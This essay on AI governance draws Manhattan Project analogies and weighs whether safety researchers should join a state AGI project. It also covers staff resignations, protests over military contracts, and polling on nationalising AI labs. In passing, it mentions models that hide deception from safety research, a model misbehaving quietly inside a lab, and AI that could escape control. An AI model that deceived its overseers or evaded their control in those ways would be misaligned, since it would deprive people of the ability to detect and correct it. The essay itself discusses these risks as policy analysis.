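Haydn Belfield, who proposed the allied partnership to build frontier AI, argued in 2022 that the atomic scientists had made a more basic mistake in thinking they were racing Hitler. German leaders decided against a crash program in June 1942. They expected a bomb to take three or four years, too late to matter, and needed the labor and materials for other weapons. The physicist Werner Heisenberg also could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Belfield thinks the scientists' advocacy mainly brought nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have never lifted a finger."

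Belfield's other case is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. In 1957 an expert panel warned that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. Secret intelligence estimates predicted that it would have hundreds within a few years, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet total at four, compared with about 40 American missiles. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the problem at RAND, concluded that he and his colleagues had spent years on an illusory threat while making a real one worse. Belfield fears that people worried about AI could make the same error about China.

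Starting the project was reasonable given what anyone could know at the time, as Belfield accepts. Germany had a uranium program when Einstein signed his letter, and Roosevelt approved the project in January 1942, five months before Germany decided to drop out of the race. The error was to keep racing for more than two years after that. Belfield's estimate of a decade also looks high. British scientists had already concluded that a bomb was feasible, and Soviet physicists understood the principles, so another country might have built one by the early 1950s.

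Governments also sometimes underestimate their rivals. Belfield notes that American officials expected the Soviets to need about ten years to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets built one in four. He also describes how, after President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969, the Soviet Union assumed that the Americans would cheat on the treaty that followed, and secretly built the largest such program in history. A country that stops unilaterally may get little benefit if nobody can verify that it has stopped.

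Someone responding to Belfield noted that other scientists at Los Alamos could have learned by late 1944 that the German threat had gone, yet hardly any left as Rotblat did. This may be partly because Groves tried to limit the news, but people who have committed years to a project also find it hard to accept that its original purpose has disappeared.

### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Comparisons between AI and the bomb have become routine in Washington. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that they are misdirecting AI policy, and that analysts have paid too little attention to what they imply about command and control, safety and the Manhattan Project itself. She compares the President, who alone can order a nuclear launch, with the chief executives who decide when to release a powerful model. An executive's decision does harm more slowly and indirectly, when other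 people misuse the model. She thinks the analogy is useful insofar as it shows the danger of leaving such decisions to one person.

The civilian control that the scientists won in 1946 left room for that danger too. People often cite the Atomic Energy Act as the legal basis for the President's sole authority over nuclear weapons, although *The President and the Bomb* points out that the Act does not address their use. Civilian control put the bomb under elected leadership but did not require anyone else's consent to use it. An AI project run by civilians could have the same flaw.

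Ownership is an obvious difference between atomic energy and AI. Universities and foundations did the early atomic research, but the government paid for the bomb and owned it. In 2023, firms built 51 notable machine learning models and governments built two, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). Congress in 1946 was deciding which officials would take over a program the government already owned. To nationalize AI, Congress would first have to take the technology from owners who can sue, lobby and fund election campaigns.

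AI also has a huge civilian market. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, argues that the difference between the AI race and the Manhattan Project is political economy, and reports a colleague's remark that winding down the bomb project would not have crashed the stock market. Stopping AI development might crash it. In 1945 atomic power was still only a prospect, so few people outside the program stood to lose money if the government restricted it. A campaign to restrain AI has to overcome commercial interests that Szilard never faced.

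After Hiroshima nobody doubted that the bomb worked, which gave the atomic scientists an advantage that AI researchers lack. Reporters called them "The Men Who Made the Bomb", and members of Congress listened. Experts still disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hatz lists this disagreement and the difficulty of detecting software among the standard objections to comparing AI to nuclear weapons.

Wartime secrecy makes the biggest difference to how campaigners can work. Until August 1945 the public did not know the bomb existed, so dissenters could only write to officials already committed to it. People have argued about AI in public for years, so in that respect today's debate is much more like the campaign of late 1945 than like the Franck Report or Szilard's petition.

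### The lessons that survive

Hatz argues that historical comparisons can be useful even when the technologies differ, because they can show which policies are unlikely to work. One such lesson from the failure of the Baruch Plan is that a proposal that freezes one country's lead will look unfair to its rival, whether the lead is in uranium or in chips. Treaties to limit the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only after both superpowers could destroy each other and saw a shared interest in restraint.

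A crisis can also temporarily widen the range of policies that governments will consider. Between 1944 and 1951, governments seriously discussed plans that would have seemed absurd a few years earlier, such as giving up the bomb to an international body. There was much less time to shape domestic law, as only ten months passed between the May–Johnson bill and the Atomic Energy Act. The scientists had an effect because they were already organized when those months began.

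Domestic and international control are hard to separate. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. The United States passed its domestic nuclear law first, but that law stopped Americans from sharing nuclear technology even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb. Strict secrecy meant to protect a country's AI research may likewise make later inspection and cooperation harder.

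Secrecy also protected the bomb less well than its supporters expected. Soviet spies got inside Los Alamos, and the philosopher Toby Ord, whose study Hatz reviews, argues from this that rival teams would stay close behind even a heavily guarded AI project. The leader would then have little time for safety work at the end, so Ord rejects plans to postpone it until just before the most powerful systems arrive.

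*Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, a 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, draws the lesson that scientists have considerable influence and agency. The atomic scientists did in 1941, when the government needed them to judge whether a bomb was possible, and again in late 1945, when Congress and the public wanted their advice. They had the least in the summer of 1945, when the bomb was almost finished and officials no longer needed the consent of the people who had built it.

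## Should safety researchers join a state project or stay outside?

Unlike the atomic scientists in the summer of 1945, an AI safety researcher can still bargain while a government AGI programme is trying to hire her. For example, the project might ask a researcher who studies deception in models at a frontier lab to lead the same work at a secure site. She could then examine the most capable models, but she would have to keep their secrets. She could speak freely if she declined, though she might know much less about the models.

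### The arguments for joining

A merged project might have the only frontier models in the West. Researchers can do some safety work on weaker public models, but a method that catches deception in those may fail on a model that is better at hiding it.

If the researcher refused the post, someone else would take it, so the effect of her refusal depends on how that person differs from her. Refusing would do little harm if the next candidate were just as careful, but it could do a great deal if that person would approve whatever the director wanted.

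Insiders may also see problems first. Hastings-Woodhouse based her reporting rules on the assumption that technical teams will be the first to know about new risks. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a partial exception. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. But Hugging Face noticed because it was the victim, and outsiders would probably have missed a model that misbehaved quietly inside the lab.

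### The arguments for staying outside

A safety researcher who joins a state project might speed it up. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and the technique helped make ChatGPT a mass-market product. Research on deception by models could have a similar effect, because leaders who trusted their models would give them more work. This objection to joining is weaker for jobs such as protecting model weights, which do little to make a model more capable.

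Her presence would also lend the project credibility. Officials could mention her when senators asked whether it was safe, even if nobody inside took her advice.

Researchers who joined a state project would have to keep its secrets after they left, because anyone who receives a US security clearance signs an agreement to protect classified information for life. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the profits from a book by Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published it without the agency's review. The government did not argue that the book contained classified information. After leaving, a cleared researcher could still give opinions about AI in general, but she might avoid the subjects she knew best.

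If she resigned, she might have to hide her reasons, as Joseph Rotblat did, and the public would learn only that she had left.

### The experience of government AI institutes

A government post can change quickly. Elizabeth Kelly, who led CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, announced her departure in February 2025. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported fears of damaging layoffs there.

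In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department picked someone else while Burns was still being onboarded. Representative Khanna (2026) wrote to the commerce secretary that the department ousted Burns four days into the job, and that many people blamed the administration's hostility to his former employer. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

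CAISI's public role reportedly shrank too. In June Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House about reports that CAISI had orders to stop publishing its tests of frontier models. A researcher who had joined to inform the public could have lost her director and the ability to publish her test results within a few months.

Her work might still have been useful, because telling a developer about a flaw can help even if the public never hears of it. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, which the company fixed within one business day.

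The UK's AI Security Institute has also hired senior people from the labs, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to IFP, the institute reported cybersecurity incidents in 2026 that were similar to OpenAI's but less involved, so at least some of its bad news became public.

Both institutes test models that other people build. Their experience is therefore good evidence about how much influence a government researcher can have, but little evidence about whether safety staff speed up the project they work for.

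### Resignations from the labs

Resignations have had a clearer effect on what lab employees may say than on what the labs build. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he expected to lose his shares. After reporters exposed the agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them. But the company had also dissolved one of its best-known safety teams, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. The employees' open letter said broad confidentiality agreements still stopped staff from speaking outside their companies.

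Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, resigned in October 2026 over military contracts. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she had stopped work in April, using sick leave and holiday, the day after Google announced a classified AI contract with the Pentagon. She also published her employment agreement, which barred staff for life from criticizing DeepMind. The company is now looking to amend that clause for existing contracts, according to Steinhorn (2026) in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, but it has not given up the military work.

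Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon deal. NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* reported that the company defended the agreement and promised to keep talking to employees.

These people could all explain their resignations in public, and Liguori could show reporters a document. Someone leaving a classified project could disclose much less, so resigning would probably achieve less.

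### Protests over military work

Google employees won their clearest victory in 2018, when thousands signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, and several resigned. Google abandoned the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it quietly removed that promise from its website in February 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*).

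During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The letter urged their companies to resist pressure to loosen limits on military AI. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the administration's move against Anthropic.

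OpenAI renegotiated with the Pentagon after a backlash from staff and customers. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the new terms would prohibit intentional surveillance of Americans, including through location data bought from companies. The NSA and other defense intelligence agencies would need a separate contract change to use OpenAI's services. A lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI called the new terms a significant improvement on surveillance but noted that they did not address autonomous weapons. Employees probably helped to win these terms, though customers were also switching to Claude in protest.

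Google's staff achieved less. More than 600 signed a letter against the company's April deal, which let the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful purpose", but Google did not withdraw from it. Employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their bargaining power since 2018.

Some DeepMind staff in London then turned to two trade unions. They want Google to restore its promise on weapons, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily but agreed to mediated talks, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). On 12 November the unions asked a government arbitration body to let them hold a ballot, as Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reported.

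Steinhorn expects about 1,200 employees to be eligible to vote. DeepMind argues that even if the unions win, it would have to bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, not over which technologies people work on.

### The July 2026 letter

Far more people signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a 28 July statement in which lab employees asked the US government to help pace AI development. They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone could understand or control, and wanted countries to prepare ways to slow it if necessary. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by 2 August.

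The number is less impressive as a share of the workforce. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a first-evening count that used LinkedIn's staff figures.

| Company | Share who signed | Signatories | Employees (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |
| All three | about 4% | 1,095 | 26,300 |

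These percentages understate the signatories' importance, because many were senior scientists who would be hard for a project to replace. But signing the letter was much easier than refusing work. The letter did not ask any lab to slow down immediately, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, stayed anonymous, according to akrolsmir's (2026) list in *Pacing the Frontier*.

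The signatories also want different things. One OpenAI employee wrote that survival required a coordinated slowdown, while another said he was not in favor of stopping. Anthropic's chief executive also signed, but he would be on management's side in any negotiation with the company's staff. US labor law does not give managers a right to bargain collectively.

The letter therefore shows that many lab employees support preparing to slow down, but it doesn't show that 1,300 of them would refuse to join a state project. An organizer could still use it as a list of people to ask.

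### Why one refusal changes little

Suppose a project needs 200 specialists and 300 qualified people exist. The project can still fill every post if up to 100 of them refuse. If 150 refuse, 50 posts stay empty, a quarter of the total. Each of the first 100 refusals looks pointless by itself, but without them the next 50 would have no effect.

Researchers could pledge not to join a state project unless it met certain terms. The pledge would take effect only once 150 had signed, so nobody would risk their career by refusing alone.

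Employees can have leverage over a lab when nearly all of them act together. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. But they had somewhere to go, because Microsoft had offered them jobs. Fortune (2025) also reported that OpenAI engineers were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI. A merger of all the leading labs would remove that kind of alternative, although it would also stop officials from replacing one lab's reluctant staff with a rival's.

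Public employment would further weaken the staff's bargaining power. Federal employees may not strike, and in 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 air traffic controllers who did. Contractors' employees can generally strike, but if a strike threatens national safety, a president can ask a court to suspend it for 80 days. Truman used this power in 1948 in a dispute at the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory. Researchers could still resign together, unless the government conscripted them.

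The best time to bargain is therefore before anyone moves to the secure site. Aschenbrenner expected a few hundred researchers to move, so a fairly small group could delay the project. This opportunity may not last. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn they want to organize before companies can claim AI has made researchers replaceable.

A refusal could also backfire, because if the most careful 150 people stayed away permanently, the project might hire less careful people in their place. Collective refusal works better as a way to win specific terms than as an indefinite boycott, so its organizers should decide beforehand which terms would end it.

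### Three questions before accepting

A researcher who has to decide alone could ask the project three questions and get the answers in writing.

| Question | Good answer | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Can she stop anything? | A training run or a new use of the model cannot begin without her signature. | She may only give advice. |
| Can she speak to Congress? | She can contact named, cleared congressional staff without asking her managers. | Every complaint goes through the project's leaders. |
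| Can she leave without penalty? | She keeps the pay she has earned and may say publicly that she left over safety. | She must give a false reason or never criticize the project. |

Officials can obstruct even a formal route to Congress. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence withheld a whistleblower's complaint from Congress for weeks, although an inspector general had judged it urgent. A right to contact congressional staff directly would be safer.

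A senior safety official's power to stop a training run is of little use if she can be fired for using it. Hsu (2026) reported in *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* that a June order moved about 8,000 high-ranking civil servants into a category of employees whom the government can fire for any reason. A safety official in such a post could be fired the same day she vetoed a run. A fixed term that only a court could cut short would protect her better.

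Before starting, a researcher could also get the project to agree on an unclassified statement she could make if she resigned, such as "I left because the project did not follow its safety rules." This would reveal no technical secrets, but Congress would know what to investigate. If the project refused to allow even that statement, it would be asking to benefit from her reputation without letting her publicly withdraw her support.

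If all three answers are bad, a researcher should usually decline, because she would be giving the project her skill and reputation with little chance of correcting it. A junior researcher is unlikely to get a veto, so the second and third answers matter more for her. Anyone who accepts could also write down what would make her leave and give a copy to a friend outside the project, since it is easy to keep lowering one's standards over years of working there.

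### Some inside, others outside

Safety researchers do not all have to make the same choice. The first few careful people inside a project could catch mistakes that nobody else would notice, while the hundredth would probably add much less. The same is true outside, where even a small group of independent experts could tell Congress whether the project's claims made sense. If every expert joined, lawmakers would have no independent expert to ask.

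Researchers who need access to model weights, such as those who study what happens inside models, have the most to gain from joining. Those who design public tests, advise Congress or train new researchers can do more of their work outside. Many non-citizens would have to stay outside because they could not get security clearances.

The outside group would need funding that the project did not control and some access to the project's models. Otherwise its expertise would gradually become outdated. Researchers could make that access a condition of joining, and those who stay outside could refuse to endorse the project until it agreed.

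## What does backing state control cost with parties and allies?

An advocate who publicly takes a side on a state AI project gains some allies and may lose others. Most of these allies are concerned with something other than catastrophe. In the United States in 2026, part of the left wanted public ownership of the AI companies because it distrusted their owners. President Trump wanted the public to share in the companies' wealth, and free-market groups opposed both ideas.

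### The left's case for public ownership

The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders make an economic case for government takeover. They point out that frontier models are expensive to train and go out of date within months, while Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only slightly worse. If investors decide that OpenAI and Anthropic will never earn enough, Schneier and Sanders want the government to take over both companies and split each in two. Public managers would run the research half under congressional oversight, much as at the national laboratories, and the data centers would become regulated utilities, like water and power companies. Researchers would earn civil-service pay and could leave if they were unhappy with it.

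Schneier and Sanders call the pursuit of AGI "fanciful" and "anti-social" and want public labs to build useful tools instead, which is nearly the opposite of an AGI Manhattan Project. An advocate who wants the state to reach AGI first would agree with them about ownership and very little else. Investors have also remained willing to fund Anthropic. Its first public share sale, on 19 November, raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

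Spencer Ackerman starts from distrust of the people in charge. His main evidence is a bill that Anthropic has been circulating in Congress. The bill would let regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Ackerman describes this as permission to kill up to 50 people. That is uncharitable, since a threshold for one emergency power does not make smaller harms legal, but it shows how a lab's safety proposal can sound to someone who already distrusts the lab.

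Ackerman also cites Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Ackerman isn't sure whether to believe such estimates. Safety researchers at the labs would find him an awkward ally, because he writes that outsiders cannot tell whether the labs are building an extinction machine, committing fraud or both, and he calls it nihilism to keep developing a technology one thinks might end humanity.

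A third argument is about winning elections. People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026) reports that, in a poll its author commissioned, far more Democratic voters supported public ownership and operation of AI than opposed it. The article advises Democratic presidential hopefuls to campaign for nationalization and suggests promoting it as a way to lower the cost of living. It mentions the attack on Hugging Face only as a reason voters have become more worried about AI.

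### The right's disagreement

Republicans disagree about state control. When Trump spoke in June of companies "giving back something to the public" through government stakes, his supporters were already angry at the industry. Lichtenberg reports that Steve Bannon's *War Room* show was attacking AI companies over copyright, lost jobs and the power of a few unelected technologists, and that the White House had repeatedly rebuffed Republican lawmakers who wanted to restrain the industry.

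Officials' interest in equity stakes in AI companies has little to do with controlling dangerous models. OpenAI reportedly offered a 5% stake in itself to reduce political pressure in Washington. A company that can buy goodwill with shares may face less scrutiny, which is the opposite of what safety advocates want.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, represents a different part of the right. He fears a "Central Government AI" and argues that labs invite nationalization when they stress how dangerous their products are. Ackerman's reasoning fits that argument, since he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and concludes that the state should own it. But the warnings could still be true, and if they are, keeping quiet to avoid a takeover would leave the public uninformed about a real danger.

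Adam Thierer's essay for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gives the fullest case against government ownership. He warns that it would damage competition and innovation because officials would have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop, choices that markets make by letting companies try different ideas and fail. He also sees dangers for national competitiveness, free speech and freedom in general. He makes the same objections to minority stakes and profit-sharing.

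Only some of these objections would appeal to safety advocates. The worry about freedom overlaps with the safety case against concentrated power. But someone who wants AI development to slow down could see the worry about innovation as a reason to support a state project. Thierer accepts broad taxes and generally applicable regulation, so an advocate who wants modest rules has some common ground with him, which backing state control could put at risk.

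Mike Masnick thinks many opponents of socialism on the right are insincere. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), he recalls that technology investors furiously attacked President Biden's mild AI policies but have been silent about Trump's plans to take shares. His example is Marc Andreessen, who said on a podcast that socialism "never works" and later accepted a place on a Pentagon policy board. Masnick goes too far in saying Trump's demand is worse than anything a Democrat has proposed. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wants ten times the share that OpenAI offered. But if Masnick is right about the investors, some free-market allies would drop their objections once a president they liked proposed a takeover.

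### Polls on ownership and regulation

The most useful poll is Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which asked 1,690 American adults about both regulation and ownership. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) breaks the answers down by party.

| Proposal | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewers examine the most powerful systems | 91% | 87% |
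| The government can block the release of a risky system | 83% | 80% |
| The government has the final say in safety disputes with companies | 53% | 52% |
| AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund | 82% | 59% |

The parties hardly differ on regulation but are 23 points apart on ownership. Even so, most Republicans supported a policy that Thierer would call socialism.

That majority may not be solid. Verasight told a random half of its respondents that Bernie Sanders had proposed the transfer, and told the other half only that "a Senator" had. With Sanders named, overall support was 64% rather than 69%, and Republican support was 48% rather than 59%. Given how Verasight weighted the sample, a gap of about five points between the halves could be chance. Verasight does not report how many Republicans were in each half, but if they made up a third, a gap of nearly ten points among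 them could also be chance. The 11-point gap is therefore only modest evidence that Sanders's name puts Republicans off.

The stock question also had no "not sure" option. When a question about who should have the final say on safety offered that option, 35% chose it. More than two-thirds of the 69% supported the transfer only "somewhat", and many of them probably had no firm opinion. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, lists wording among the reasons for caution, along with objections about property rights and discouraged investment.

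Wording made an even larger difference in polling on the government's stake in Intel. Napolitan News Service (2025) found in August that only 23% of voters thought it appropriate for the federal government to take a significant stake in a private company, but 43% favored the Intel stake and 38% opposed it. Voters also wanted the government to sell the shares as quickly as possible, by 43% to 32%. In July 2026 CNBC likewise found voters wary of government ownership, according to a headline in Opinion Today (2026).

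Support also depends on who is president. In a poll covered by The Washington Times (2025), 83% of Republicans favored the Intel stake, while 51% of Democrats opposed it even though Sanders supported the idea. A year later, Democrats supported the AI stock transfer much more than Republicans did. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but each policy was more popular with the party whose side had proposed it.

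A vague liking for socialism is even weaker evidence. Cygnal's *How Socialism & Negative Emotions Are Driving the Election and Trump Defection* argues that voters who respond well to the word are thinking of healthcare, housing and corporate power, and do not want the government to own the economy. This reading fits the Intel results better than it fits Verasight's.

Verasight did not ask about merging the labs into one AGI project. Its respondents might support a public shareholding and still dislike a secret government program. Fear of falling behind China is the usual reason for such a program, but only 25% of respondents were very concerned about that, compared with 46% who were very concerned about AI systems that humans can no longer control or shut down.

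### The cost of backing a takeover

Backing state control can damage an advocate's credibility. Suppose she asks Congress to require independent testing, and critics call this the first step towards government control. She can answer that she wants only testing. If she then endorses nationalization, the critics can quote her, and legislators may treat her next modest proposal as another step towards a takeover. Her colleagues may face the same suspicion even if they oppose a state project.

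Backing state control can also lose votes for those modest rules. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate. A testing bill might have 62 supporters, including six conservatives who feel safe backing it because free-market groups have called it reasonable. If the bill's best-known champions call for nationalization and those groups withdraw their support, the bill would fail if just three senators followed them. Senators who favor public ownership could not replace those votes, because nearly all of them would already have supported the bill.

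Advocates who back state control would lose more support among legislators and organized groups than among the public, since about 80% of Republicans in the Verasight survey want the government to be able to block a release. The loss would matter more to someone who needs Republican votes soon than to someone preparing ideas for a future crisis.

Third, backing state control ties the cause to whichever administration would run the project. Several commenters on the Schneier and Sanders essay accepted public ownership in principle or left the question open, but did not believe the current administration would run the labs for the common good. Another distrusted governments regardless of who led them. A handful of blog comments cannot represent the public, but national polls show similar doubts. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026)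 reports that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI in an October AP-NORC poll. *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found in February that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI.

An advocate who supports a state project only under a responsible president can't choose who will control it later. A project that began in 2027 could come under a new president two years later. If she endorsed it under Trump, many Democrats would associate safety work with him. If she waited for a Democrat, Republicans could call the project a partisan seizure of private companies.

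It is also unclear which party would be the better ally. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found in September that Democrats had a significant advantage on AI. A few weeks later, few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

### The cost of opposing a takeover

Opponents of a state project risk looking like defenders of the companies. In the Verasight survey, 43% of respondents thought AI companies propose regulation mainly to benefit themselves, and only 9% thought they do so mainly to protect the public. An advocate who used to work at a lab, or whose salary depends on a donor with shares in one, will have trouble persuading the first group that she opposes nationalization for the public's sake.

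The suspicion may be strongest among Democrats. In the Axios (2026) ranking of company reputations, OpenAI scored 12 points higher with Republicans than with Democrats, up from one point in 2024. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) found that voters overall now fear large technology companies more than big government. Warnings about state power, once a safe appeal to the right, may therefore persuade fewer people than before.

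Opposing state control could also lose advocates support on the left. Labor groups worried about jobs and campaigners against monopolies have members, local branches and experience in elections, which safety organizations mostly lack. These groups might still support a testing bill whose sponsors reject public ownership, because it gives them part of what they want, but they would have less reason to put money and volunteers behind it.

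An advocate can limit this damage by saying what she would have the government do instead. Davidson and Hadshar oppose a merger but support strong regulation, and so does Kokotajlo. The obvious proposal is to give the government power to block a dangerous release, since this has almost equal support in both parties and would be hard to mistake for a favor to the companies. But the poll showing that support was taken before any campaign against the idea, so it probably overstates how much would last.

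Advocates who only work on safeguards partly avoid both labels, but opponents of a government takeover can still accuse them of preparing one, and supporters can ask why they won't say whether it should happen.

### Votes and campaign money

In July 2025, before most of these arguments were made, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. It remains the clearest vote in Congress on AI. Safety advocates had opposed the moratorium alongside child-safety groups, Democrats and conservatives who wanted to protect the states' powers. The count overstates how much senators agreed, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter, voted to remove it once it was sure to lose. Still, safety advocates could win in a coalition with conservatives when the question was whether states could regulate AI and nobody had to take a position on federal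 ownership.

AI money in the 2026 midterm campaign also went to a fight over regulation. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers that included Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor safeguards. A victory for either side would be weak evidence of what voters think of a state AGI project. Anthropic's gift also adds to the appearance problem, because critics can describe the campaign for safety rules as one company's campaign against its rivals.

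After the election, the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark founded and chairs, titled its statement on the Senate results "The pro-human movement is winning". Voters choose senators for many reasons, so the results could support that claim only if candidates' positions on AI made a measurable difference. Even then, the results would show a gain for supporters of regulation in general, but not whether welcoming or resisting a government takeover had helped.

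A better test would split its sample, as Verasight did. Pollsters could describe the same testing bill to everyone, then tell one group that its sponsors also want to nationalize the labs, another that they oppose nationalization, and a third nothing more. The differences between the groups would show how each stance affects public support for the bill. Without such evidence, the losses of support described here are reasonable inferences, and nobody can show that any of the stances has won or lost safety advocates support.

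### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape control. It also says Anthropic has used its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for rules that serve its own interests. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

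The signatories include Max Tegmark, MIRI's president Nate Soares, and leaders of PauseAI and ControlAI, two groups that campaign to stop or restrain the development of superintelligence. Guillaume Verdon, who as "Beff Jezos" founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, also signed. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that coalition members "disagree on almost everything" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed.

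The statement leaves out who should build advanced AI, or whether anyone should, which probably made the coalition possible. Verdon would have found it hard to sign a sentence asking the government to take over Anthropic, and Hendrycks has argued against an American AGI Manhattan Project. A sentence rejecting all government control would have been just as hard to sign for those who want the state to halt the race. They could share a distrust of a company that seeks power "in the name of the greater good", and the same words could later be used against a state project.

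The statement had no visible effect on investors, who the next day made Anthropic's share sale the largest ever. It may also have annoyed potential allies inside the company, where almost a tenth of employees had signed the July letter asking the government to help pace AI development. Its supporters could reply that they meant to damage Anthropic's reputation for safety, and that this damage may take longer to show. But if Congress asked the signatories what should replace the present arrangement, they would have to choose between private labs, a state project and no superintelligence, and the coalition would probably split.
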